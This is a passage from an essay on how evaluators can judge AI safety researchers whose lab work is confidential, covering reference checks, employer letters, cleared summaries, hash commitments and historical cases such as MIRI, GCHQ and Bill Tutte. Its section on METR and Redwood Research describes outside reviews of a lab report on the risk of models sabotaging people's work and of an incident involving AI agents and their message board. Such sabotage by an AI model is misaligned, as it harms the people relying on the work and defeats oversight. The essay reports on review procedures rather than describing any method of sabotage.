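The ranking in question 3 uses numbers because a comparison with named colleagues would assess people who never agreed to it. A named comparison may be acceptable if one of the candidate's former colleagues now works for the evaluator and has agreed to be used for comparison. A rank also depends on the group, since someone ranked seventh out of ten senior researchers at a frontier lab may be stronger than someone ranked first out of ten recent graduates. Asking for this overall judgement before any detailed ratings is sensible because Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, found signs that supervisors judge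 overall performance more easily than its separate parts.

Question 5 tells the interviewer more about the researcher's contribution than "Was she important?", to which nearly everyone will say yes. "It would have happened two months later" is a modest but believable answer. If the referee says "Not at all", that is a large claim, and the interviewer should ask whether anyone else on the team could have done the work. Question 6 lets a referee reveal a relative weakness without criticising anyone, which may be all that someone with a non-disparagement clause can safely do.

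The interviewer should write down the answers nearly word for word and, as with a candidate, stop the referee if they start describing the project.

### When a referee says almost nothing

A lab's HR department may confirm only the job title and dates of employment. According to OPM, many employers refuse to say anything negative about former staff because they fear a defamation suit. The simplest way to enforce that is to say nothing about anyone. HR then gives the same answer for the best and worst researchers on the team, so the evaluator learns almost nothing else. The lack of criticism isn't reassuring either, because agencies sometimes settle disputes by promising a departing employee a "clean record", according to MSPB's *Reference Checking in Federal Hiring* (2005), a report by the US board that oversees federal employment practice.

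Evaluators in other fields run into the same limit. MSPB cites a 1998 survey of 854 human resources professionals, in which 91% were satisfied with what they learned from references about facts such as work history. Only 45% were satisfied with what they learned about whether the former employer would rehire the person, and 30% about job qualifications. It is better to ask the HR department for dates and individuals for judgements.

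Vague praise from an individual is harder to interpret. Peres and Garcia (1962), also in Pajo's review, analysed 625 reference letters for engineers and asked supervisors which adjectives fitted their best and worst staff. Words about mental agility separated the two groups best, and words about being cooperative and considerate separated them least. Peres and Garcia suspected that referees who can't recommend someone's work call them nice instead. A lab colleague may do the same because they worry that more specific praise would break their NDA.

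When a referee gives a vague answer, the interviewer can often tell whether confidentiality is the reason by asking a question that needs no secrets. Suppose a referee says, "He was great to work with, very supportive." The interviewer asks where he ranked out of ten colleagues. If the referee answers, "Second, and the first was our team lead," confidentiality was probably the reason for the vague answer. If the referee again says that everyone liked him, the evaluator has learned little about his research and should ask someone else. The evaluator should leave the score unchanged, since the referee was told they could skip questions.

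### Three referees, one opinion

Referees usually disagree more than one might expect. In 1952 Mosel and Goheen compared 2,500 references on 904 applicants for civil service jobs. Pajo reports that 80% of the correlations between referees rating the same person on the same quality were below 0.40. Some of that disagreement is error, but some arises because a manager and a junior colleague see different aspects of a person. If one referee says a candidate is brilliant at research and another says the candidate is poor at explaining it, both may be right.

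When three people from one team agree closely, they may all have seen excellent work, or they may all be repeating what the team lead said at a meeting, so their agreement needs checking. If the errors in referees' opinions correlate at *r*, then *k* referees provide about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three teammates whose errors correlate at 0.7 provide about as much as 1.25 independent referees, while three people from different places whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide about as much as 2.1. Nobody knows the value of *r* for a particular team, but a fourth teammate will add less information than one outsider.

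The invented candidate who "led the biosecurity tests that made the lab delay its new model" has three references. Her manager says the sentence is accurate. A teammate agrees, but when asked what he saw himself, he says he worked on another part of the project and heard about her role from the manager. A scientist at an outside testing organisation, who worked with her for three weeks, says that she answered every question about the design of the tests herself and that he doesn't know why the lab delayed the model.

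All three confirmed that she worked on the tests. The evaluator has two sources for her leading role, the manager and the scientist, because the teammate only passed on the manager's view. Only the manager said that the tests caused the delay, and the manager may have wanted credit for it. The evaluator should record that claim as "supported by the manager only" and, if the decision about her depends on it, look for someone who took part in the decision to delay.

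### Asking people the candidate did not name

Some evaluators also contact people the candidate didn't list as references. Recruiters call these "backdoor references", and Walsh and colleagues suspect that they are more likely to bring up problems such as rudeness, since the candidate didn't choose them. They can also balance a list made up of the candidate's friends. In AI safety, where many people have worked together, finding someone who knows the candidate may take a single message.

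That same closeness makes the practice dangerous. A message to a friend at the lab can reach the candidate's manager the same day, and a candidate who was only exploring a move may lose projects, a promotion or the job. The friend also takes a risk by replying. The candidate hasn't agreed to the enquiry and doesn't know what was said, so they can't correct mistakes or point out any past rivalry with the friend over credit. Indiana University's *Reference Check FAQ* requires staff to inform candidates before contacting any references, and other evaluators would do well to adopt the same rule.

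An evaluator can get most of the benefit of speaking to people beyond a candidate's list while still asking for consent. It can name one or two such people to each finalist and let the candidate veto anyone without giving a reason. It can also end each call by asking who else saw the work closely, then check with the candidate before contacting that person. Candidates may veto someone to keep a job search private or avoid an old quarrel, so the evaluator shouldn't treat a veto as an admission of a problem. If a candidate vetoes every manager the evaluator names, the evaluator still lacks a manager's view and can ask whether a manager from an earlier job would do.

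An evaluator may hear an unsolicited warning, perhaps from an acquaintance at a conference who says the candidate "had problems" at the lab. The evaluator should ask whether the person saw anything themselves and whether the evaluator may raise it with the candidate, without naming the source if necessary. A second-hand rumour that nobody will vouch for should stay out of the file and the panel's discussion. A first-hand account of serious misconduct, such as faked results, is worth pursuing, but the candidate should be told what is alleged and have a chance to answer before the panel decides.

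## Independent checks by people with confidential access

Her manager's word is still the only support for the hypothetical biosecurity candidate's claim that her tests made the lab delay its model. The lab's own records might settle the question, since minutes of the launch meeting would show what worried the people there, and the test plan should have a name and a date on it. Outsiders can't read either document, but the lab can confirm facts from them in a letter, let one trusted person read them, or clear a short description for release. A researcher can also publish a digital fingerprint of a text, called a hash commitment, to show later that nobody has changed it.

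The costs below are rough estimates for one candidate.

| Check | Who must agree | Likely cost | The most it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's letter | The lab and the person who signs | Two or three hours of a manager's and a lawyer's time | The lab stands behind certain facts about the role |
| Reviewer with access | The lab, the candidate, the reviewer and any colleagues they interview | $3,000 to $10,000, and several weeks | An independent expert has seen records that support the claim |
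| Cleared summary | The lab | Half a day for the researcher and a few hours at the lab | The researcher may repeat these words; their accuracy needs separate confirmation |
| Hash commitment | The lab, if the text contains its information | A few minutes, usually free | This exact text existed by a certain date |

### Letters from the employer

Immigration officials have long had to judge people whose industrial work is unpublished, and their rules are a useful guide to what an employer's letter should contain.

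The US grants O-1 visas to people of "extraordinary ability". The rule is reproduced in *8 CFR 214.2(o)* by NAFSA, an association for international education. It requires employers and experts who write in support to describe the person's achievements factually, and to explain their own expertise and how they came to know the facts. A scientist without a major prize needs three of eight kinds of evidence. Scholarly articles are one kind and a critical job at a distinguished organisation is another, so a researcher with no papers can qualify. If the list doesn't suit the occupation, the applicant can submit comparable evidence.

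The rule for permanent work-based immigration, in NAFSA's *8 CFR 204.5*, calls for letters that give the writer's name, address and title and a specific description of the applicant's duties. If an applicant can't get such a letter, officials will consider other documents. Evaluators should also accept other documents, because a lab may refuse to write a letter.

The UK's Global Talent visa has a digital technology branch, where applicants must meet two of five criteria. The government's *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology* lists research "published or endorsed by an expert" as one of them. Another is a significant contribution to a technology company. In *How to Apply for a Digital Technology Global Talent Endorsement*, the barrister Bregstein says applicants might prove this with an employer's letter and product designs that show their own part. This is risky for lab researchers,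 since the designs may be confidential. Applicants can also rely on innovation as an employee, but they often need something like a patent application, according to Irwin Mitchell's *The UK’s Global Talent route for tech experts*. This option therefore rarely suits researchers whose lab keeps their methods secret.

Bregstein explains that this branch also requires recommendation letters from experts at three different organisations, each of whom must know at least 12 months of the applicant's work in detail. This sensibly guards against three colleagues repeating one opinion, but a researcher whose work never left the lab may not know three such experts.

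Leaders in a field who apply through the branch for academics and researchers need two letters. *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader* asks for one from an eminent person who knows the applicant's work and one from a senior expert who can assess it objectively and need not know the applicant. The Royal Society's *Route 4* adds that an employment contract cannot replace a recommendation letter and that peer reviewers must declare conflicts of interest. Asking for both knowledge and independence works well for published research, but when the research is confidential, the independent expert probably hasn't read it and can judge only the applicant's reputation.

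An evaluator can borrow the format of these letters but should be careful with an old visa letter that a candidate happens to have. Only a US employer or agent can file an O-1 petition, so an employer who praises the applicant usually wants the visa granted. A new letter could follow these steps:

1. The candidate drafts four or five factual sentences about the role, without methods or results.
2. A manager who saw the work corrects them, and the lab's lawyers check that it can release them.
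3. The manager signs, and adds which facts they know first-hand and which come from records.
4. The evaluator confirms that the letter is genuine by writing to the manager's company address.

The biosecurity candidate's letter might read:

> From March 2024 to January 2026 she was one of six researchers on our biosecurity testing team. She designed the test plan for one model and supervised the two people who carried it out. I was her manager and approved the plan. I can't comment here on the results or on the company's release decision.

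The last sentence keeps readers from taking the letter as confirmation that her tests delayed the model. The letter confirms her role but doesn't show whether the plan was good. If the lab won't write a letter, that shouldn't count against her.

### How METR and Redwood got access

A reviewer with access is an independent person whom a lab allows to inspect confidential material and report a limited conclusion. Governments have long used such reviewers for classified science. The closest recent examples in AI are METR and Redwood Research, which have reviewed whole labs.

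In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the terms of that review. Wijk and colleagues describe the terms on which METR and Redwood investigated the 2026 Hugging Face incident at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample test data, and written and spoken answers from staff | About 1,300 unredacted records of what AI agents did, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and conversations with staff |
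| Who set the scope | Anthropic asked for comments on its argument and redactions; METR chose its own follow-up questions | Both sides agreed on seven questions; OpenAI set the dates |
| What the lab could remove | Confidential information; Anthropic checked METR's text before publication and changed nothing | Any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |
| Limits the reviewers disclosed | Answers they couldn't publish, figures they couldn't verify, only one staff interview | Gaps in the data, limits on quotation, their own interest in good relations with labs |

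METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked the company to confirm each one and explain briefly. It published the questions but couldn't publish the answers. To guard against misleading answers, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see them, and got permission to interview staff who hadn't yet seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

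Anthropic initially described a certain kind of pressure on the model during training as negligible. When METR asked for details during the review, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who could ask only fixed questions would have missed this.

METR also told readers that it judged the redactions justified on balance, and it identified the only ones that affected its assessment. The review took about ten weeks. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report, again with an unredacted copy, and promised an updated review if changes to the public version affected its opinions. A review of a person's work should likewise name the document versions the reviewer read.

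The reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more, raising the number of agent records from about 285 to about 1,300. To check whether this set was complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the record behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many of the records were missing small parts, they estimated that the set captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

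Wijk and colleagues couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement at the front of their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the noted redactions.

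OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the reviewers' work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's analysis. But the reviewers didn't see the report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. A reader could easily mistake their involvement for an endorsement of the company's account.

### Senator Blumenthal's objection

On September 9, 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman to complain about the terms of the review. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed data on only one week, and limited other access. He asked whether OpenAI had refused any request, whether the reviewers had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation, and whether they had received data on related activity that other researchers had since found on a public website. Blumenthal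 has a bill that would make independent audits mandatory, and he uses the case to argue for it in the letter.

The complaint about dates is largely right. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the agent records the reviewers read dated from July 7 or later. "Dictated" is too strong a word for how the questions were set, since six of the seven closely resembled ones METR had published before the agreement. But the scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and whether the incident fitted a wider pattern. Even good answers to the seven questions could leave out much of what a senator would want to know.

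If a candidate or their lab chooses which year of work the reviewer examines, they can choose the best one, and an honest reviewer will then report that the work was excellent. The evaluator should therefore choose the period, or at least record who chose it.

### From reviewing a lab to reviewing one person

Suppose the lab agrees to let someone check the biosecurity candidate's claim. The procedure could be much smaller than METR's:

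1. The evaluator and the candidate write down the claims to check and the period to cover.
2. They and the lab agree on a reviewer who knows the subject and has no job application, grant or dispute pending with any of them.
3. The reviewer signs an NDA that explicitly allows them to report answers to the fixed questions below, and reads the records at the lab so that no documents leave.
4. The reviewer asks for anything that seems to be missing and interviews two colleagues, at least one of whom the manager didn't choose.
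5. The lab checks the answers for secrets but can't rewrite them. If it removes one, the form shows "withheld by the lab".

The colleagues need written permission that names the reviewer and the subject. Korbak and colleagues, one of whom claims to have been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. An employee who wants to help a former colleague get a job should be able to find out what the company allows.

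The reviewer answers each question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell" where possible, plus a sentence that the lab can clear:

> (1) Do dated records show that the candidate did the stated part? (2) Did anyone else do as much of it? (3) Do the records show that the work affected the decision named in the claim? (4) Would the work meet the standard of good published research in the field? (5) Who chose the records you read? (6) What did you ask for and not receive?

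For the biosecurity candidate, the answers might be "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2. The answer to question 3 might be "can't tell", because the minutes list her results alongside two other reasons for the delay. The evaluator can then credit her with leading the tests without deciding what caused the delay. Three days of a reviewer's time at $1,500 a day would cost $4,500, plus the cost of the lab's own staff and lawyers.

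Getting the lab to agree is the hard part. Anthropic and OpenAI got expert criticism and some public credibility from METR's reviews. A lab gets very little from helping a departing employee, who may be joining a competitor, and it takes on legal work and some risk of a leak. It might agree if the researcher is moving to a government institute or a nonprofit that it already works with, or if it wants to reassure future recruits that confidential work won't ruin their careers.

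The reviewer's independence is also harder to protect. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. The press, a senator and rival researchers were all examining the incident they wrote about. Few people will look into a review of one person's career, so a reviewer who favours the lab has less reason to fear exposure. The pressure to favour the lab is greatest when the candidate's best work embarrassed it. A retired researcher or a professor with no plans to work with labs would be more independent, but a lab has less reason to trust someone it doesn't know.

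A reviewer assessing one researcher also needs to know who produced which work, and labs don't keep records for that purpose. METR didn't need this information because it was judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions. Code histories show who submitted a change, but an AI agent may have written it, and a project's best idea may have come up in an unrecorded conversation. Any answer about one person's share also implies something about colleagues who haven't agreed to be assessed.

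Neither METR's reviews nor the visa schemes offer individual researchers this service. It is unclear whether anyone else runs a standing service, so an evaluator should expect to arrange the review from scratch. Outside assessors who already work inside a lab could perhaps do it with less effort. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. But such assessors would still need the lab's permission to examine a person's record, and they would depend on its goodwill every day. For now, such a review is probably worth attempting only for a senior appointment or a large grant that depends on one claim.

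### A summary the lab clears for release

A cleared summary asks much less of the lab. The researcher writes half a page about the work and their part in it, the manager corrects it, and whoever handles publication review removes anything confidential. The lab then gives written permission that states who may see the text and whether they may quote it. The result might look like this:

> In 2025 I led a three-person team that tested whether one of the company's safeguards could withstand deliberate attack. I chose the attacks and wrote the analysis. The company changed the safeguard after reading our report. The company removed one detail from this summary that would help a reader judge how difficult the work was.

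The last sentence is based on the OpenAI investigation, where the reviewers and the company agreed on wording to describe the redactions. Without that sentence, a reader might conclude that the problem was easy. The lab has to approve it too, and may prefer to say nothing.

Clearing a statement for release doesn't establish that it is true. METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that the company would check METR's review for confidential information, not approve its conclusions. A lab lawyer who clears a researcher's summary may also have checked only for secrets. If so, the evaluator knows that the summary can be shared but has only the candidate's word that it is accurate. The researcher should ask the manager to add a separate line, such as "I have checked these statements and they are accurate", with a name and date. The summary is then about as strong as an employer's letter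 and usually describes the work in more detail.

It is best for researchers to agree on the summary before leaving the lab. Afterwards, they can't look up dates or old reports, their manager may have moved on, and the lab no longer needs to keep them happy. But the lab may overlook a request made during the notice period because of the exit paperwork, and a request made just before giving notice may reveal a job search. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking the lab to clear a few sentences about their work at the end of every project, when people still remember who did what. If a lab will clear a summary only in return for a new non-disparagement clause, the researcher should see a lawyer before signing.

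An evaluator can't require a summary cleared by the lab, because researchers who left years ago may have no way to get one. A fellowship programme that regularly takes people from the same labs could send each lab a one-page template and ask whether it would routinely clear summaries written to it.

### Fingerprints of a document

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. A toy version gives each letter a number, from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies it by the letter's place in the word, and adds up the results. For LEAK, the sum is 12×1 + 5×2 + 1×3 + 11×4 = 69.

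Suppose a researcher publishes "69" in March and reveals the word LEAK in September. Anyone can repeat the sum and see that it matches. If she had changed the word to LAKE, the sum would be 67 and the check would fail. But KALE also gives 69, so a dishonest researcher could substitute KALE for LEAK without anyone noticing. Real hash functions make such matches extremely hard to find. A common one, SHA-256, produces a 64-character fingerprint, and changing a single comma in a long report gives a completely different result.

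To make a hash commitment, the researcher:

1. writes the text and adds a long string of random characters at the end;
2. runs the file through SHA-256, using a device on which they are allowed to keep it;
3. publishes the fingerprint through a service that records the date, since anyone can backdate a post on their own website;
4. keeps the exact file, because saving it in another format changes the fingerprint.

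To check the commitment later, the evaluator gets the file, runs it through SHA-256 and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

The random characters stop outsiders from guessing the text. If the text were only "The monitor missed 38% of attacks", a competitor who suspected the wording could fingerprint the sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and learn the real number by seeing which fingerprint matched the researcher's.

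A matching fingerprint shows that the text existed by the recorded date. It doesn't show who wrote the text, because anyone with a copy can make the same fingerprint, or whether the text is true or important. A candidate could also commit to ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so an evaluator should ask how many commitments the candidate made, although there is no way to check the answer.

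An evaluator needs the original text to check it against a hash commitment, so the commitment doesn't help while the text stays confidential. It works best for something the researcher was always free to keep, such as a forecast about published models written on their own time. A reviewer with confidential access can also list the hash of every document they read, so that anyone who gets access later can tell whether the lab has changed one.

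Publishing a fingerprint doesn't give a researcher the right to keep the document it was made from. Someone who copies a confidential report to a personal laptop so they can later prove its date may face the kind of claim that xAI brought against Xuechen Li. If the document belongs to the lab, the lab should make the fingerprint and keep the file, and the researcher should leave with only the 64-character fingerprint and written permission to use it. The researcher then relies on the lab to preserve the file, because nobody can check the fingerprint without it.

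## How secret research was judged in earlier cases

Governments and companies kept research secret long before frontier labs existed, and someone always had to judge how good the researchers were. Outsiders could rarely ask a reviewer who had access to the work. In a few cases the work, or at least its outcome, later became public, so we can check how well those outsiders judged.

### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

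The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations working on AI safety. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares gave several reasons on MIRI's behalf in *2018 Update* (2018).

MIRI worried that a theory of how to make AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would do no harm. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which its own results would resemble.

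The worry also affected how researchers thought. Some, including Soares, noticed that they avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did the outsiders little good.

When MIRI did not publish a result, donors could not tell whether it was dangerous, unfinished, or something nobody had wanted to spend a month writing up.

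Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers, get outside feedback and persuade donors. MIRI hoped to make up for some of this with workshops, internships and a summer programme, where its staff could get to know people. He did not mention the difficulty that future employers would have in judging MIRI's own staff. In the same post, he told engineers that they could apply without a PhD or any research experience. An engineer hired this way who left three years later might have had no public research from before or during the job.

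### How donors judged MIRI

Small donors kept giving. MIRI (2018) opened a fundraiser four days after the announcement and collected $946,981 from 345 people, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. Nobody knows how much it would have raised without the policy.

Larks, a pseudonymous donor, had been reviewing AI safety organisations every year since 2016. Larks (2019), in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, compares this task to a securities analyst's. The 2018 review was awkward because MIRI had published almost nothing that year and planned to spend about $4.8 million the next. Larks reasoned that refusing to fund secret research would encourage people to reveal dangerous ideas for money, while funding it on trust would reward anyone who claimed to have an important secret, including people who had produced nothing or had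 fooled themselves.

Larks thought large donors might read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, but didn't know whether MIRI had arranged this. Larks had given to MIRI for many years and considered its earlier work groundbreaking, but gave it nothing this time because of the lack of disclosure. MIRI's large budget and reserves also counted against it. Larks planned to start paying individual researchers after they had done something useful. Donors who do this don't have to trust a promise, but they can't reward work that stays secret.

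By contrast, Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, had started funding MIRI two years before the policy and continued afterward. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains the early grants. The later ones appear in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and a 2020 write-up.

| Grant | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Saw value in MIRI, but doubted its approach and had trouble judging the technical quality |
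| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | An outstanding outside researcher had praised one of MIRI's results |
| 2019, after the policy | $2.65 million over two years | A committee investigated the grant |
| 2020, after the policy | $7.7 million | Pros and cons much as before; the committee's combined judgements set the amount |

In 2017, the outside researcher praised logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI had published it, so an expert could read it. Two years later, that review was still evidence that MIRI employed capable people, but it was no evidence about the new programme, which approached the problem from different angles. Asking a committee helps to even out individual quirks, but it adds little if all the members are relying on the same old papers.

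Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI even though, after the favourable review, its advisers still left it doubtful about the value of MIRI's research. It thought the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and a funder with many other grants can take that risk. Larks admired MIRI but stopped giving, having less money and several other organisations to choose from that did publish. An employer filling one permanent post is in a position more like Larks's.

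At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its new research had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. It has since largely given up technical research to campaign on government AI policy, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *MIRI*.

Larks's caution looks sensible in hindsight, but the outcome doesn't show that Open Philanthropy judged badly, since most long shots fail. MIRI's announcement of disappointing results does count against the suspicion that it was only pretending to have something, because a charlatan would have had little reason to make it. The outcome is almost no evidence about individual staff. An engineer may have done excellent work for three years on an idea that failed, and a later employer can't check because MIRI didn't publish most of that work.

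### Three cryptographers at GCHQ

In traditional encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, which they must exchange safely beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with a practical method, now called RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard.

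Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography before anyone published it. James Ellis proposed what he called "non-secret encryption" in an internal report in 1970. According to MDWiki's *James H. Ellis*, he took the idea from a wartime Bell Labs paper about protecting phone calls by having the recipient add noise to the line and then subtract it. Bruce Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes Ellis's scheme as thoroughly impractical. Ellis's colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical schemes.

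Suppose that all three had applied for university posts in 1985.

| | What an outsider could have found | What GCHQ knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis | A degree from Imperial College London | Had the basic idea in 1970 |
| Cocks | A medal at the 1968 International Mathematical Olympiad | Devised essentially RSA in 1973 |
| Williamson | A medal at the same Olympiad | Devised a close relative of Diffie and Hellman's method in 1974 |

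A university committee would have ranked these applicants far below the Americans they had beaten to the invention by several years, and would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, because by then everyone credited other people with it. The Olympiad medals were a real clue to ability, but Cocks and Williamson had won them 17 years earlier. The committee would probably have learned more from a structured interview on a published problem in number theory than from any search of the record.

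People with clearance knew about the three men's work. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) quotes a note that the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, cited all three in a secret 1986 review. If one of the review's readers had been free to give a reference, it could have changed the committee's mind.

GCHQ published the story in December 1997. Ellis, who had written the account it released, had died less than a month earlier, according to a news report preserved on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1997). Once the method was public, any mathematician could confirm that it worked, but the dates were harder to confirm because the papers came from the agency claiming priority. A post on Cryptography Stack Exchange points to a December 1977 paper by Ellis that someone later obtained from the NSA under freedom-of-information law. A copy from a second archive helps, although the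 two agencies are close allies and the paper is slightly later than the American publications. Schneier reports that experts believe the claim, and Diffie was ready to accept that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

Even full access would not have shown how important the work was. In the 1977 paper, seven years after his first report, Ellis wrote that GCHQ was still considering possible applications and that many colleagues feared impostors would make the method unusable. A cleared reviewer that year might fairly have called it correct, clever and of doubtful use. The published version became the foundation of most everyday internet security, as the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes. Reviewers inside a frontier lab have the same difficulty. They can usually tell whether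 a safety method works on the lab's current models, but not whether the whole field will use it in ten years.

### Bill Tutte's Cambridge fellowship

Cocks and his colleagues got no outside credit for their secret work while it stayed secret. Bill Tutte, a wartime codebreaker, probably did.

Tutte was a research student in chemistry at Trinity College, Cambridge, when he joined Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, in 1941. Tutte (2000), in *At Bletchley Park*, guessed that the recruiters chose him for his reputation as a solver of puzzles. In 1940, he and three friends had published a way to divide a square into smaller squares of different sizes, a problem they had worked on for fun. He had no experience in codebreaking, so this was the best available evidence of his ability to do the secret work.

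Tutte's great success was working out the structure of a cipher machine that the German army used for its most important messages. *Professor William T. Tutte* (University of Waterloo, 2002) describes how he did it. A German operator had sent almost the same 4,000-letter message twice on the same settings, and a colleague of Tutte's used this mistake to extract the string of letters that the machine had added to disguise the message. Tutte wrote out the string in rows of different lengths and looked for repeating patterns. The patterns suggested one wheel with 41 positions and another with 23. Over the following months, he and his colleagues worked out all twelve wheels of the machine, which none of them had ever seen.

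Bill Tutte's colleagues at first thought he wasn't working, because he spent so much time staring into the distance, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Trinity honours alumnus and Second World War codebreaker Bill Tutte* (2025). A reference from one of them in the autumn of 1941 might have been poor. A few months later, nobody with access to his work could have doubted him, because a wrong account of the cipher machine would have produced gibberish instead of German. Very little AI safety research can be tested so clearly.

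Trinity then elected Tutte to a research fellowship. The college now calls him the only person it has made a Fellow for research that had to remain classified, and science.ca's *William Tutte* also attributes the fellowship to his codebreaking. Norman Biggs, a mathematician who knew him, however, wrote in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Tutte, William (Bill) Thomas* (2008) that it is unclear how the fellowship came about. Biggs repeated a story from one of Tutte's friends, who was stopped in the street by a Fellow and told that they had just elected Tutte "but we don't know what he has done or where he lives".

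The date of the election is uncertain too. Biggs puts it at the end of the war, both there and in The Independent's obituary, *Professor W. T. Tutte*, but the obituary's heading and a Royal Society record place Tutte at Trinity from 1942. If the earlier date is right, the electors could have considered his reconstruction of the machine but not the statistical method he later devised for finding the starting positions of its wheels.

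The secret work probably counted. Two chemistry papers and an article about squares are weak grounds for a fellowship in mathematics, and the Fellow's remark is what one would expect if most of the electors relied on somebody else's word about the secret work. Nobody seems to have recorded who that person was or how much they were allowed to say.

The choice turned out very well. Tutte used the fellowship to write a doctoral thesis and a series of papers that made graph theory, the mathematics of networks, a serious subject. Employers could then judge him on his published work. The University of Waterloo in Canada hired him in 1962 and built a department around him, and none of his colleagues there knew about the codebreaking, according to Harper (2014), in *Keeping Secrets*. Trinity had trusted secret evidence just enough to give him a few years to produce work he could publish. A fellowship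 programme could make a similar bet on a researcher leaving a frontier lab.

### Weapons laboratories and universities

Tutte's election was a one-off. Institutions that regularly deal with classified research tend either to get security clearance for reviewers or to leave the research out of the assessment.

Nuclear weapons laboratories have their secret work reviewed by experts with security clearances. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two US laboratories that design nuclear warheads, check each other's work, and US law requires teams of experts to challenge each laboratory's yearly assessment of the weapons it is responsible for. The reviewers understand the subject and come from a rival institution with an incentive to find mistakes. Frontier AI labs also have well-qualified rivals, but OpenAI is very unlikely to let Google DeepMind inspect its unpublished research, whereas the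 government owns both weapons laboratories and can order them to cooperate. Like METR's reviews of AI labs, which judged a report or an incident, these reviews judge a weapon rather than the career of anyone who worked on it.

Many universities, including MIT and Stanford, generally keep classified research off their main campuses. MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site. Professors at such universities build their careers on open publications, because the outside experts who write letters for a promotion committee can assess only what they can read. A scientist who arrives after fifteen years at a weapons laboratory may therefore look like a beginner.

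A university could instead ask for letters from experts with security clearances. But the committee members would still be voting on work they hadn't seen, much like the Fellows of Trinity. They would need to know how each expert was chosen and what the expert had been allowed to read. An academic committee considering someone from a frontier lab has the same choice. It is fairer to tell the candidate at the start whether unpublished work can count.

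### Which cases become famous

Tutte and the GCHQ cryptographers are famous because their secret work turned out to be brilliant. Secret archives presumably also record clever schemes that failed and whole careers that produced nothing useful, but agencies have little reason to declassify mediocre reports, and few people would write about them if they did.

Organisations also choose what to release and when. GCHQ released two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany its director's speech at MIT about encryption. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* suggests that the agency may have wanted to remind the audience of its credentials. A frontier lab can likewise release its best old research to attract recruits.

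A candidate who says "Cocks had no papers either" is right that someone with no publications can do first-rate work, but the comparison doesn't make it more likely that the candidate has done so. To estimate that likelihood, an evaluator would need to know how often secret research turns out to be good among everyone who did it, including the people nobody has heard of.

MIRI's case is more informative than the others in this respect because MIRI announced its secret programme at the start, so outsiders were watching before anyone knew the result and would have heard about a success or a failure. Even so, some of its secret results may be permanently lost. Larks knew of one that MIRI had decided to withhold in 2010 and had still not released eight years later, and wondered whether MIRI had forgotten about it.

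## Silent departures and disputed dismissals

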